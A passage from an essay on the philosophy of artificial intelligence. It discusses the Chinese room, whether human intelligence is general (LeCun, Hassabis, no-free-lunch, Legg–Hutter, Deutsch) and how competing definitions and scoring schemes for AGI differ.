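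Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this view means that the only way to be sure that someone thinks is to be that person. In practice, people find out whether a student understands a poem by asking questions. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance". He admitted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how well machines could play the imitation game.

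### The Chinese room

Searle's 1980 thought experiment is about a machine that would pass Turing's oral examination. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could draw such conclusions from stored information about restaurants, and supporters of strong AI claimed that it literally understood the stories.

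Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to work out which characters to pass out in response to which others, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the rules a program. The rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese.

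The encyclopedia entry reduces the argument to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Supporters of the systems reply agree that Searle would not understand Chinese, but they say that the whole system would. The system includes Searle, the rules, the stored characters and the scratch paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

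According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block both replied that this would be more like having two people in one head. If someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would express the memories and opinions that the program supplied, not Searle's. His ignorance of Chinese therefore does not show that nobody there understands it. Searle had already considered the idea of two subsystems and objected that the quality of the answers is the only reason to believe in a second one that understands, and that the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

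This objection is fair, but Searle needs more than a lack of evidence for understanding. His argument requires that there be no understanding anywhere in the system, and he supports this mainly by reporting what he himself would understand as one part of it. But a neuron doesn't understand English either, even though it is part of a person who does.

The robot reply is that the program lacks contact with the world. People know what hamburgers are because they have seen and eaten them. A computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs could connect the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers, and so might understand the word. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding is more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some he passes out move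 the legs, but he doesn't know this, and they are all meaningless shapes to him. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, but it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong.

Other critics proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, as an emulation would. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to the program. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He admits that if a robot behaved like a person, we could not help believing it had a mind until we learned that it was only following a program.

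Philosophers disagree about the argument. One complaint was that the room was too unrealistic to teach us anything, because no program could talk like a native speaker. Language models have weakened that complaint. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that they fatally undermine Searle's argument. But fluent answers alone cannot refute it, because Searle assumed perfect answers from the start. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people accept that language models have passed the Turing test but, in line with Searle's argument, still deny that they are intelligent.

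### Storms and sums

Searle thought his opponents were confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a fire does not burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulation of lactation produces no milk, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. Two years earlier, Dennett (1978) had similarly remarked that nobody expects to get wet near a simulated hurricane.

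Arithmetic is different, because simulating it produces a real result. A laptop simulating a pocket calculator that multiplies 17 by 23 displays 391, the actual product. A character in Hofstadter's dialogue asks whether computers do only fake calculations. She says that if real calculation had to include what a schoolchild goes through, we would need a very complicated program that sometimes got careless and doodled on its paper.

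The philosopher Fred Dretske held that adding machines do not really add, and that people add by using them. Searle similarly says that a computer does not know that its "4" means 4. They may be right about meaning, but that makes no difference to a customer whose bill the machine adds up, because arithmetic, as a task defined by its result, is complete when the total is correct.

Proofs, translations, chess moves and weather forecasts are like sums, because the output is what people wanted. Bodily tasks are more like storms, because a simulated nurse can't lift a real patient. But if engineers connect the program to a robot that lifts the patient, that is no longer a simulation. The encyclopedia gives the example of an artificial heart, which pumps real blood and so seems more like a heart made of a different material than a simulation of one.

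The hard cases are the inner tasks. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, proposes a test that would settle them. A property is an "organizational invariant" if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the pattern in which its parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Flying is not an organizational invariant, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same pattern of interactions as it had in the air. Digestion is not one either, because metal parts could interact in the same pattern without breaking down any food. A simulation that copies the pattern reproduces the invariant properties and only simulates the others.

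Chalmers argues that most mental properties pass the test. Knowledge is a partial exception, because nobody can know that it is raining unless it is, but he thinks a copy would contribute as much to knowledge as the brain does. To argue that experience passes too, he first supposes that neurons and silicon chips with the same pattern of interactions would produce different experiences. Surgeons could then install a chip circuit beside a patient's neural circuit, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might turn an experience of red into one of blue, yet the patient would not react, because the pattern of interactions would stay the same. Chalmers thinks it absurd that experiences could change back and forth without the patient noticing.

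One can resist Chalmers's conclusion by accepting that experience might change unnoticed, though that sounds strange. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, also rejects it, and holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Reichert makes a more modest point in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, and it seems correct. He argues that the rainstorm example shows that a simulation need not share the properties of the real thing, but not that computers cannot be conscious. To reach that conclusion, Searle needs a separate reason to think that understanding is like rain and not like arithmetic, which the Chinese room was supposed to provide.

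### Measuring by behaviour alone

In his emulation argument, Chalmers avoids this dispute by stipulating that intelligence is measured by behaviour, meaning a system's physical outputs. He points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Someone who loses a job to such a machine, or is cured by a drug it designed, has little reason to ask whether it understood what it was doing.

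However, Chalmers concedes a good deal to Searle and Block with this stipulation. A machine could meet his standard and understand nothing, so the conclusion that there will be artificial intelligence is no longer about minds. Block's conversation machine would also count as intelligent within the limits of its table. Chalmers calls behaviour a weak basis for claims about minds, partly because of such tables. He believes a system with the right internal organisation would also have a mind, but needs a separate argument to show it.

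Measuring physical outputs also leaves out the status of whoever produces them. A machine in a jury room could say "guilty" in the same tone and at the same moment as a juror would, but because it is not a juror, it would not have cast a vote.

### Tasks that require being human

Status tasks provide a very short argument against the claim that an artefact can do everything a human can do:

1. Humans can serve on juries.
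2. The law allows only humans to serve on juries.
3. So no artefact can do everything that humans can do.

The claim is trivially true if "machine" is defined broadly enough to include humans, and trivially false for artefacts if "everything" includes serving on a jury. These results are compatible because human jurors are machines in the broad sense but are not artefacts. Neither result is evidence about what engineers can build. A legislature could reverse the second by admitting computers to juries, without making the computers any more capable.

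Other status tasks depend on history rather than law. Dretske compared the mental states of artificial systems to counterfeit money, which may be identical to real money but has the wrong origin. The comparison fits promises well, whether or not it fits minds. Suppose Anna promises Ben, as his friend, to come to his wedding. If she sends a more entertaining guest in her place, she has still broken her promise. Ben's other friends cannot keep it for her either, so a machine's inability to keep it is not a weakness specific to machines.

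One way to decide what to exclude is to imagine a capable human who lacks the status a task requires. A foreign visitor is not allowed to serve on an English jury but can listen to the evidence and judge whether a witness is lying. The visitor's exclusion is not evidence of poor judgement, and neither is a machine's. The comparison should therefore include judging the evidence and exclude only the right to vote on the verdict. Giving birth divides in a similar way. Most people cannot do it at any given time, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for that, but whether an artificial womb could bring a baby to term is an engineering question. One survey of AI researchers makes a similar exclusion, with jury service as its example.

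Tasks that involve inner experience should not be excluded for the same reason. No law or definition settles whether a machine can enjoy strawberries, so excluding enjoyment sets aside an open question.

Excluding status tasks means the claim no longer covers everything a human can do, and some of what it omits matters a great deal to people. A defendant may want a jury of other humans because the jurors could one day be on trial themselves, not because they are the best judges of evidence.

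The boundary is also easy to abuse. If any preference for humans turns a job into a status task, people who think machines can do everything humans can are able to exclude nursing as soon as patients ask for a human nurse. Their opponents can make any task impossible for a machine by adding "as a human" to its description. For example, no machine can prove a theorem as a human mathematician, even if its proof matches the mathematician's line for line.

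Comforting someone is harder to classify. A letter of condolence may help until the reader learns that a machine wrote it. The same letter would also stop helping if the reader learned that a stranger had written it and signed a friend's name, so the failure is not evidence that the machine writes badly. But the reader wanted to hear from someone who shared the loss, and better writing would not have provided that.

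## Whether human intelligence is itself general

Descartes called human reason a universal instrument, and many AI researchers still treat human intelligence as the standard example of general intelligence. Others think people are specialists who mistake their own abilities for the full range of possible abilities. If they are right, a machine could match humans without being general.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

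In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. One of them, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In his view the phrase means human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He gave the example of chess, where playing well means exploring a tree of possible moves, and people lack the speed and memory to do much of this.

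Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that human brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on very broad data) are approximate Turing machines. He was impressed that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

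LeCun replied in his own post. He granted that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but said such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He said that what matters is performance with limited resources, as in a game of chess.

LeCun could easily concede this, since anyone patient enough can carry out a table of rules with pencil and paper. But following a table that someone else has supplied is different from learning, which is what Hassabis was talking about.

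Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong if taken literally. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) mentions the reason, which goes back to an argument Putnam published in 1963. For any program that guesses the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, a second program can run the first and print the opposite of each guess. The resulting sequence is computable, since a program prints it, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time and data it has. A third program could predict this sequence, but another sequence would defeat the third program. So no single program can predict every computable sequence, even though each sequence has some program that predicts it. If people are computable too, no person can predict every computable sequence either.

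A person can "learn anything computable" if that includes being given the instructions, but so can a laptop. If it means working out any computable pattern from examples, no algorithm can do it. Hassabis may have meant only that brains can learn a very wide range of things. LeCun would probably agree, but he thinks that range is tiny compared with everything there is to learn.

### Counting functions

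To show how tiny, LeCun did a calculation about eyesight. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off at a given moment, a yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a cat is in view, is a function that assigns an answer to every pattern of active fibres.

With two fibres there are four patterns, and so 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. With five fibres there are 32 patterns and more than four billion functions. With a million fibres there are 2^1,000,000 patterns, or about 10^301,030, and the number of functions is

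2^(2^1,000,000).

LeCun then estimated how many of these a brain could compute. He assumed 10¹⁴ synapses and allowed 32 bits to describe each one, which makes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits for the whole brain. There are 2^(3.2×10¹⁵) ways to set that many bits, so brains can compute at most that many functions. This is almost zero as a fraction of all the possible functions, so LeCun concluded that people are ridiculously specialised.

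LeCun's arithmetic is right, but no physical machine could be general by this standard. To be able to represent every yes-or-no function of n inputs, a device needs at least 2ⁿ bits, one for each input pattern. The 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits LeCun attributes to the brain are enough for 51 inputs. A computer that stored one bit in every atom of the observable universe could handle about 265 inputs. It could not represent every way of sorting black-and-white pictures of 17 by 17 pixels into two groups, because each picture has 289 inputs. The calculation therefore shows only that brains are finite, which Hassabis had not denied.

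It is also odd to count most of these functions as tasks that people cannot do. Nearly all of them can be specified only by listing the answer for every input pattern. With a million fibres, the list would have about 10^301,030 entries, so nobody could even set the task.

LeCun might say that these functions look patternless only to us. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he compares them to the motion of the molecules in a gas. People can measure a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and call the rest heat. He thinks the molecules may be moving in a highly structured way that people are not wired to perceive.

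That could be true of a particular gas, but not of most functions. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, so fewer than 2ᵏ functions have a description that short, whatever language the descriptions are in. An alien mind might find different functions simple, but not many more of them. LeCun makes nearly the same point in the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), where he says that any measure of complexity will classify almost everything as random. Every possible mind is then a specialist in LeCun's sense, so the word doesn't distinguish humans from machines.

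A thought experiment in the earlier interview is better evidence that people are specialised. LeCun imagines cutting someone's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed, random way. No information is lost, but points close together in the world now arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. He is sure that even an infant given this device would never learn to see as well as other people.

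Nobody has done the experiment, but he is probably right. Unlike the patternless functions, this task has plenty of structure, but the visual cortex would fail at it because the cortex evolved for a world in which neighbouring points tend to belong together. Still, a human engineer could undo the shuffle by finding out which signals vary together. A part of the brain can be very specialised even if the person can eventually work around its limits with tools.

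### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun also supports his view with the "no free lunch" theorems, which he takes to show that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. In 1996 David Wolpert proved the best-known version for learning, which is that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over all possible problems. On yes-or-no problems, they are right 50 per cent of the time on average, the same as tossing a coin.

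A small example shows why. Suppose there are only three pictures, A, B and C, and each has the label 0 or 1. There are eight possible ways to label them:

| Picture | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. If both labels are 1, only the 7th and 8th labellings are still possible. One gives C a 0 and the other a 1, so any guess is wrong under one of them. The same happens with any other pair of labels.

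Over all eight labellings, it makes no difference how clever the learner is. A learner that always gives C the same label as B is right for the 1st, 4th, 5th and 8th labellings, and one that always gives C the opposite label is right for the other four.

Ebtekar and colleagues give the general rule, which follows from counting. If there are k possible labels and the learner has seen the labels of m of the n inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give each possible label.

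They illustrate it with a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. The learner finds out that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8, and 11 goes to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and those that send 0 to 0 are no more numerous than those that send it to 7 or 15. One of the alternatives is

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where the result is the remainder after dividing by 19. It agrees with all three examples and sends 0 to 9.

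If a system counts as general only when it beats chance on average over all possible problems, the no free lunch theorem rules out general systems, whether they are machines or human brains. But the theorem cannot show that machines will fail at something people do. To match people, a machine needs to be good only at the problems people are good at, and the theorem allows that.

### Why structure in the world limits the theorem

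Wolpert's theorem averages over all possible functions with equal weight, but in the real world some functions are more likely than others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, explain this difference in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a long string of coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

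The probability that a program could shorten a randomly chosen string of bits by k bits or more is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ. For shortening it by 20 bits, this is about one in 500,000. A randomly chosen problem therefore almost always contains nothing to learn. Goldblum and colleagues showed that the labels in real datasets compress far more than random labels would.

They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the true labels more readily than random ones. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner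 biased towards simple answers can do well on many kinds of real problems. Researchers once designed separate methods for images, speech and text, and now use transformers for all three, which supports this conclusion.

Ebtekar and colleagues largely agree, but they ask what justifies a learner in expecting simple patterns. Past success doesn't justify this, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem, and the theorem applies to that too. Evolution can't create such a preference from nothing either. They imagine a population of creatures, each computing a fixed function, with every possible function equally common. Each day the creatures face one input, and those that give the wrong output die. After three days all the survivors are right about the first three inputs, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Learning can start only if some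 functions are more common than others from the beginning. They suggest that this was true of early life, because molecules form simple computing devices more easily than complicated ones.

This is a version of the old philosophical problem of how to justify believing that the future will resemble the past. The problem remains unsolved, but it applies to people as much as to machines.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

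*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an exact definition of the universal intelligence that Hassabis distinguished from general intelligence. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Informally, the paper defines intelligence as how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is whatever sends the observations and rewards. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change strategy.

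The formal definition is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is never more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

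Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits. A specialist earns the full reward in the most complex one and nothing in the others, so its score is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the complex one, so its score is 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.19, roughly 190 times higher. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. They point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

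The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to this measure, because the environments do not have equal weights. An agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but it is not computable, so nobody could build it. Nobody can calculate a score exactly either, because K is not computable.

Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score on their measure of universal intelligence. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but thought it possible that people would score no higher overall than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is devoted to processing signals from human sense organs. This supports Hassabis's distinction, since a person could have very broad abilities and still be far from the top of the scale.

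*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) identifies two problems with the measure. First, an environment's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it. In a language with a two-bit command for the rules of chess, Deep Blue would seem quite intelligent. Second, almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the few simpler ones.

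The second problem makes the measure a poor guide to whether machines can do what people do. Describing an operating theatre or a courtroom surely takes more than 100 bits, so an agent could be hopeless in both and still lose almost none of its score. The measure also ignores how much time and memory an agent uses. Legg and Hutter accept that an unfeasibly large lookup table would count as highly intelligent if it scored highly.

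### Whether it is circular to call humans general

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues set out the case against human generality more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They consider two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking, handling objects and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They say both reasons are circular, because people define generality by listing what humans can do and then hold up humans as the perfect example of it.

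Their main evidence is again chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but ordinary computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that he only seems good because we compare him with other people, who are all bad at chess. They add that bats and other animals can do things people cannot, such as navigate by echolocation. In their view, people are extremely adaptable, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address.

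The charge of circularity is right if "general" just means "able to do what humans do". "Humans are general" is then true by definition, and as trivial as "humans are machines" is when "machine" means any law-governed system. But we can define generality without mentioning humans. We could choose tasks from many fields, including some that nobody had seen before, and count how many an agent learns to do in a given time. People would do much better on such a test than octopuses, crows or Deep Blue. People can therefore be more general than these others even if nothing is general without qualification.

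The chess example shows how well people do one task, not how many tasks they can do. Carlsen loses to a program that can only play chess. A person who learns the rules in an afternoon and plays badly has still added chess to many other abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that people can quickly learn a wide range of incredible things.

The claim about evolution is harder to assess. Taken strictly, it seems false, because humans did not evolve to prove theorems or land aeroplanes. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that people do these things by reusing abilities that did evolve, such as counting and steering. That is plausible, but if evolved abilities also let people do quantum mechanics, they cover a very wide range of tasks.

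Goldfeder and colleagues are not persuaded by Hassabis's point about Turing machines. They write that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, people have finite time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a small fraction of all possible problems. They are right, but the same is true of any computer. LeCun told Manyika that his objection is to the word "general", and much of the dispute does seem to be about that word.

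Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists will usually beat generalists, because a system with finite energy has less for each task when it has more tasks to learn. They say, for example, that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. If they are right, a single machine that matches the best human at every task would be a worse design than many specialised machines.

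This argument assumes that tasks compete for resources. Sometimes they do, and training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each. But tasks can also share structure, so that learning one helps with another, as the paper acknowledges. The paper treats networks that send each question to a specialised part as a concession to specialisation, but they are equally good examples of one machine doing many things. If a network can choose the right part for each question, it has the selector that a box containing a calculator, a chess program and a translation program would need.

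### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch believes almost the opposite of LeCun. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle come to understand anything that anyone could understand.

He points out that small changes sometimes give a system unlimited reach. Tally marks are impractical for large numbers, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any whole number. He thinks something similar happened in human evolution, and that once our ancestors could create new explanations and criticise them, no explanation was permanently out of reach.

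His argument for this can be put as a dilemma. If an alien understood something that no human ever could, what would prevent humans from understanding it?

1. The obstacle may be speed or memory. But people already extend their memory with paper and their speed with computers, and could go on doing so.
2. The obstacle may be something that no amount of speed or memory would overcome. Deutsch says that this amounts to claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

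The second step is weak. If the alien understands the thing, it is inexplicable only to humans. The linguist Noam Chomsky gives the example of a rat, which can learn to run many kinds of maze but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, even though there is nothing supernatural about prime numbers. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans may be in the same position with consciousness. There could be a natural explanation of how brains produce it that our minds cannot grasp.

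Deutsch can answer that rats are a bad comparison because they do not create explanations. On his view, people are above a threshold beyond which minds can improve only in speed and memory. That may be true, but nobody has proved it. Turing could prove that one machine can imitate all the others because he had an exact definition of a Turing machine, and there is no comparable definition of an explanation. People have understood the insides of stars and atoms, which shows that human understanding reaches very far but not that it has no limit. If there were explanations we could never grasp, we might not notice that we lacked them.

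The first step has a problem too. A computer might carry out the alien's reasoning and print the result, and a person might check every line without understanding the whole, much as Searle follows the rules in the Chinese room. Extra speed and memory help people calculate, but Deutsch also needs to show that people can always turn a calculation into understanding.

Even if Deutsch is right, some explanations may take longer than a human lifetime to reach. He is asking what people could understand with unlimited time and aids, while LeCun is asking what brains do well with the resources they have, so people could be universal in Deutsch's sense and still be narrow in LeCun's.

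### A smaller target

If humans are specialists, a machine can do everything a human can do without being good at every possible problem, because it needs only the abilities that humans have. It could fail at nearly all of LeCun's 2^(2^1,000,000) visual tasks and still see as well as a person. Some people take the limits on generality as a reason to think that AGI is impossible, and they are right if "general" means "good at every possible problem".

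LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science. Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", but they want researchers to aim for machines that can learn to outperform humans at every human task and to do useful tasks that humans cannot.

If Deutsch is right, a machine that could not create new explanations would fall short of humans however many separate tasks it mastered. He still thinks a machine that can create them is possible, because his physical principle implies that a computer can do whatever a brain does. He has argued that building one requires understanding how people create explanations, and that adding more skills to existing programs will not be enough.

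Human intelligence may be hard to reproduce even if it is not general. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that the things people find easiest, such as walking across a cluttered room, tend to be hard for computers, while chess and arithmetic are easy for them. Goldfeder and colleagues explain this by evolution, since the skills that people needed to survive evolved over a far longer period. If this explanation is right, engineers will find it hardest to reproduce the abilities in which humans are most specialised.

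## How definitions of general capability change the answer

Even if general capability requires only human abilities, someone must decide which abilities count and how good a machine must be at each. AI companies and researchers do this when they define artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their definitions differ so much that the same machine can be AGI under one and fall well short under another.

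### Three axes

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions along two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. A bright eighteen-year-old can't remove an appendix as a qualified surgeon can, but could learn to. The second is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the widest scope, since it covers every computable environment.

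Doing and learning overlap, because learning is one of the things humans do. People can pick up a new card game in an evening, so a machine that can do everything humans can do must be able to do that too. The distinction between doing and learning matters mainly when a list of tasks leaves learning out, as lists of jobs and exam questions often do.

A third axis is the human standard, which can be an average adult, the best specialist at each task, or humanity as a whole. Take translating a contract from Finnish into Korean. Most adults can't translate a line of it, so a machine that can't either is their equal at this task, but it is hopeless by the standard of a specialist. (Goldfeder and colleagues mention a different third axis, for whether a system has subjective experience, but leave it out because they know of no test for it.)

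### Where five definitions fall

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is about what machines do, and it covers only economically valuable work. It doesn't specify which humans, or how to measure "most". In a town whose only workers are ten surgeons and ninety cleaners, with each surgeon earning ten times as much as each cleaner, the surgeons would earn about 53 per cent of the total pay. A machine that outperformed the surgeons but could do nothing else would outperform humans at most of the town's work measured by pay, but only a tenth of it measured by jobs.

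Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid of levels in 2023. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes its two dimensions as depth (performance on particular tasks) and breadth (generality across tasks). AGI has to combine "performing a wide range of tasks" with "matching or exceeding human levels". The human standard varies by level. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The grid improves on a single yes or no because people who use it have to specify a level, though they still have to choose the tasks.

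The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations were from the old ones. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from ten million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent, unless its programmers had built in a book of openings. A system with many skills but no ability to gain more would rate poorly. The definition provides a scale but sets no threshold, and Chollet accepts that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

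Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". "Cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing, and "humans" could mean a typical person or all people together. In his later dispute with LeCun, he described a general system as one that could in theory learn anything computable. This changes the definition on the first two axes.

The most detailed attempt is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI at least as good as a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its mental skills. The paper explicitly rejects the standard of humanity as a whole and excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how.

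| Definition | Do or learn | Scope | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified |
| Morris and colleagues | Do | A wide range of tasks | Adjustable, by percentile of skilled adults |
| Chollet | Learn | A chosen range of tasks | No pass mark |
| Hassabis | Do | Nearly all human cognitive tasks | "Humans", unspecified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly do, with some tests of learning | Core human cognitive abilities | One well-educated adult |
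| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learn | Anything important, including things humans cannot do | Better than humans |

The last row is the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose in place of AGI. They think a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that each of the other definitions fails at least one of these criteria. Definitions that cover everything are not feasible. Definitions that refer to humans are inconsistent, because they call something general that isn't. OpenAI's definition cannot be assessed, because the list of jobs to check keeps growing.

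The complaint about consistency concerns the word "general", and a definition can be clear even if its name is badly chosen. The complaint about assessment is more serious, but it also applies to the critics' own proposal. They argue that learning has an obvious measure, which is how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Someone must still choose those tasks, though, and "anything important" is no easier to list than "economically valuable work".

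### How a definition becomes a score

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests rely on. Psychologists developed it using factor analysis, a method of finding which test results tend to rise and fall together from person to person. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

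From this they take ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. They divide each one further. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of induction (4 per cent), deduction and understanding other people's beliefs (2 per cent each), and planning and adapting to unstated rules (1 per cent each). Evaluators score a system on tasks of each kind and add up the marks, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

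The tasks vary a lot in difficulty. One is to say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Another is to find the value of k for which

∫₀^∞ kx e^(−2x) dx = 1.

The integral without k is 1/4, so the answer is 4, but many well-educated adults couldn't work that out. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 per cent describes someone who has mastered every area tested, which goes beyond having a degree. Their human standard is therefore higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

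Equal weighting has some odd results. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is one of ten speed tests, so it counts for 1 per cent of the total score, as much as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues place the abstract puzzles that Chollet designed to measure intelligence under on-the-spot reasoning, and that whole category counts no more than hearing. They chose equal weights to reward breadth but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

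Adding the marks also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90 per cent, although it would forget each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is hard to reconcile with adding the marks.

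*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recomputes the scores with different kinds of average. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the marks for the ten abilities, each between 0 and 1, the score is

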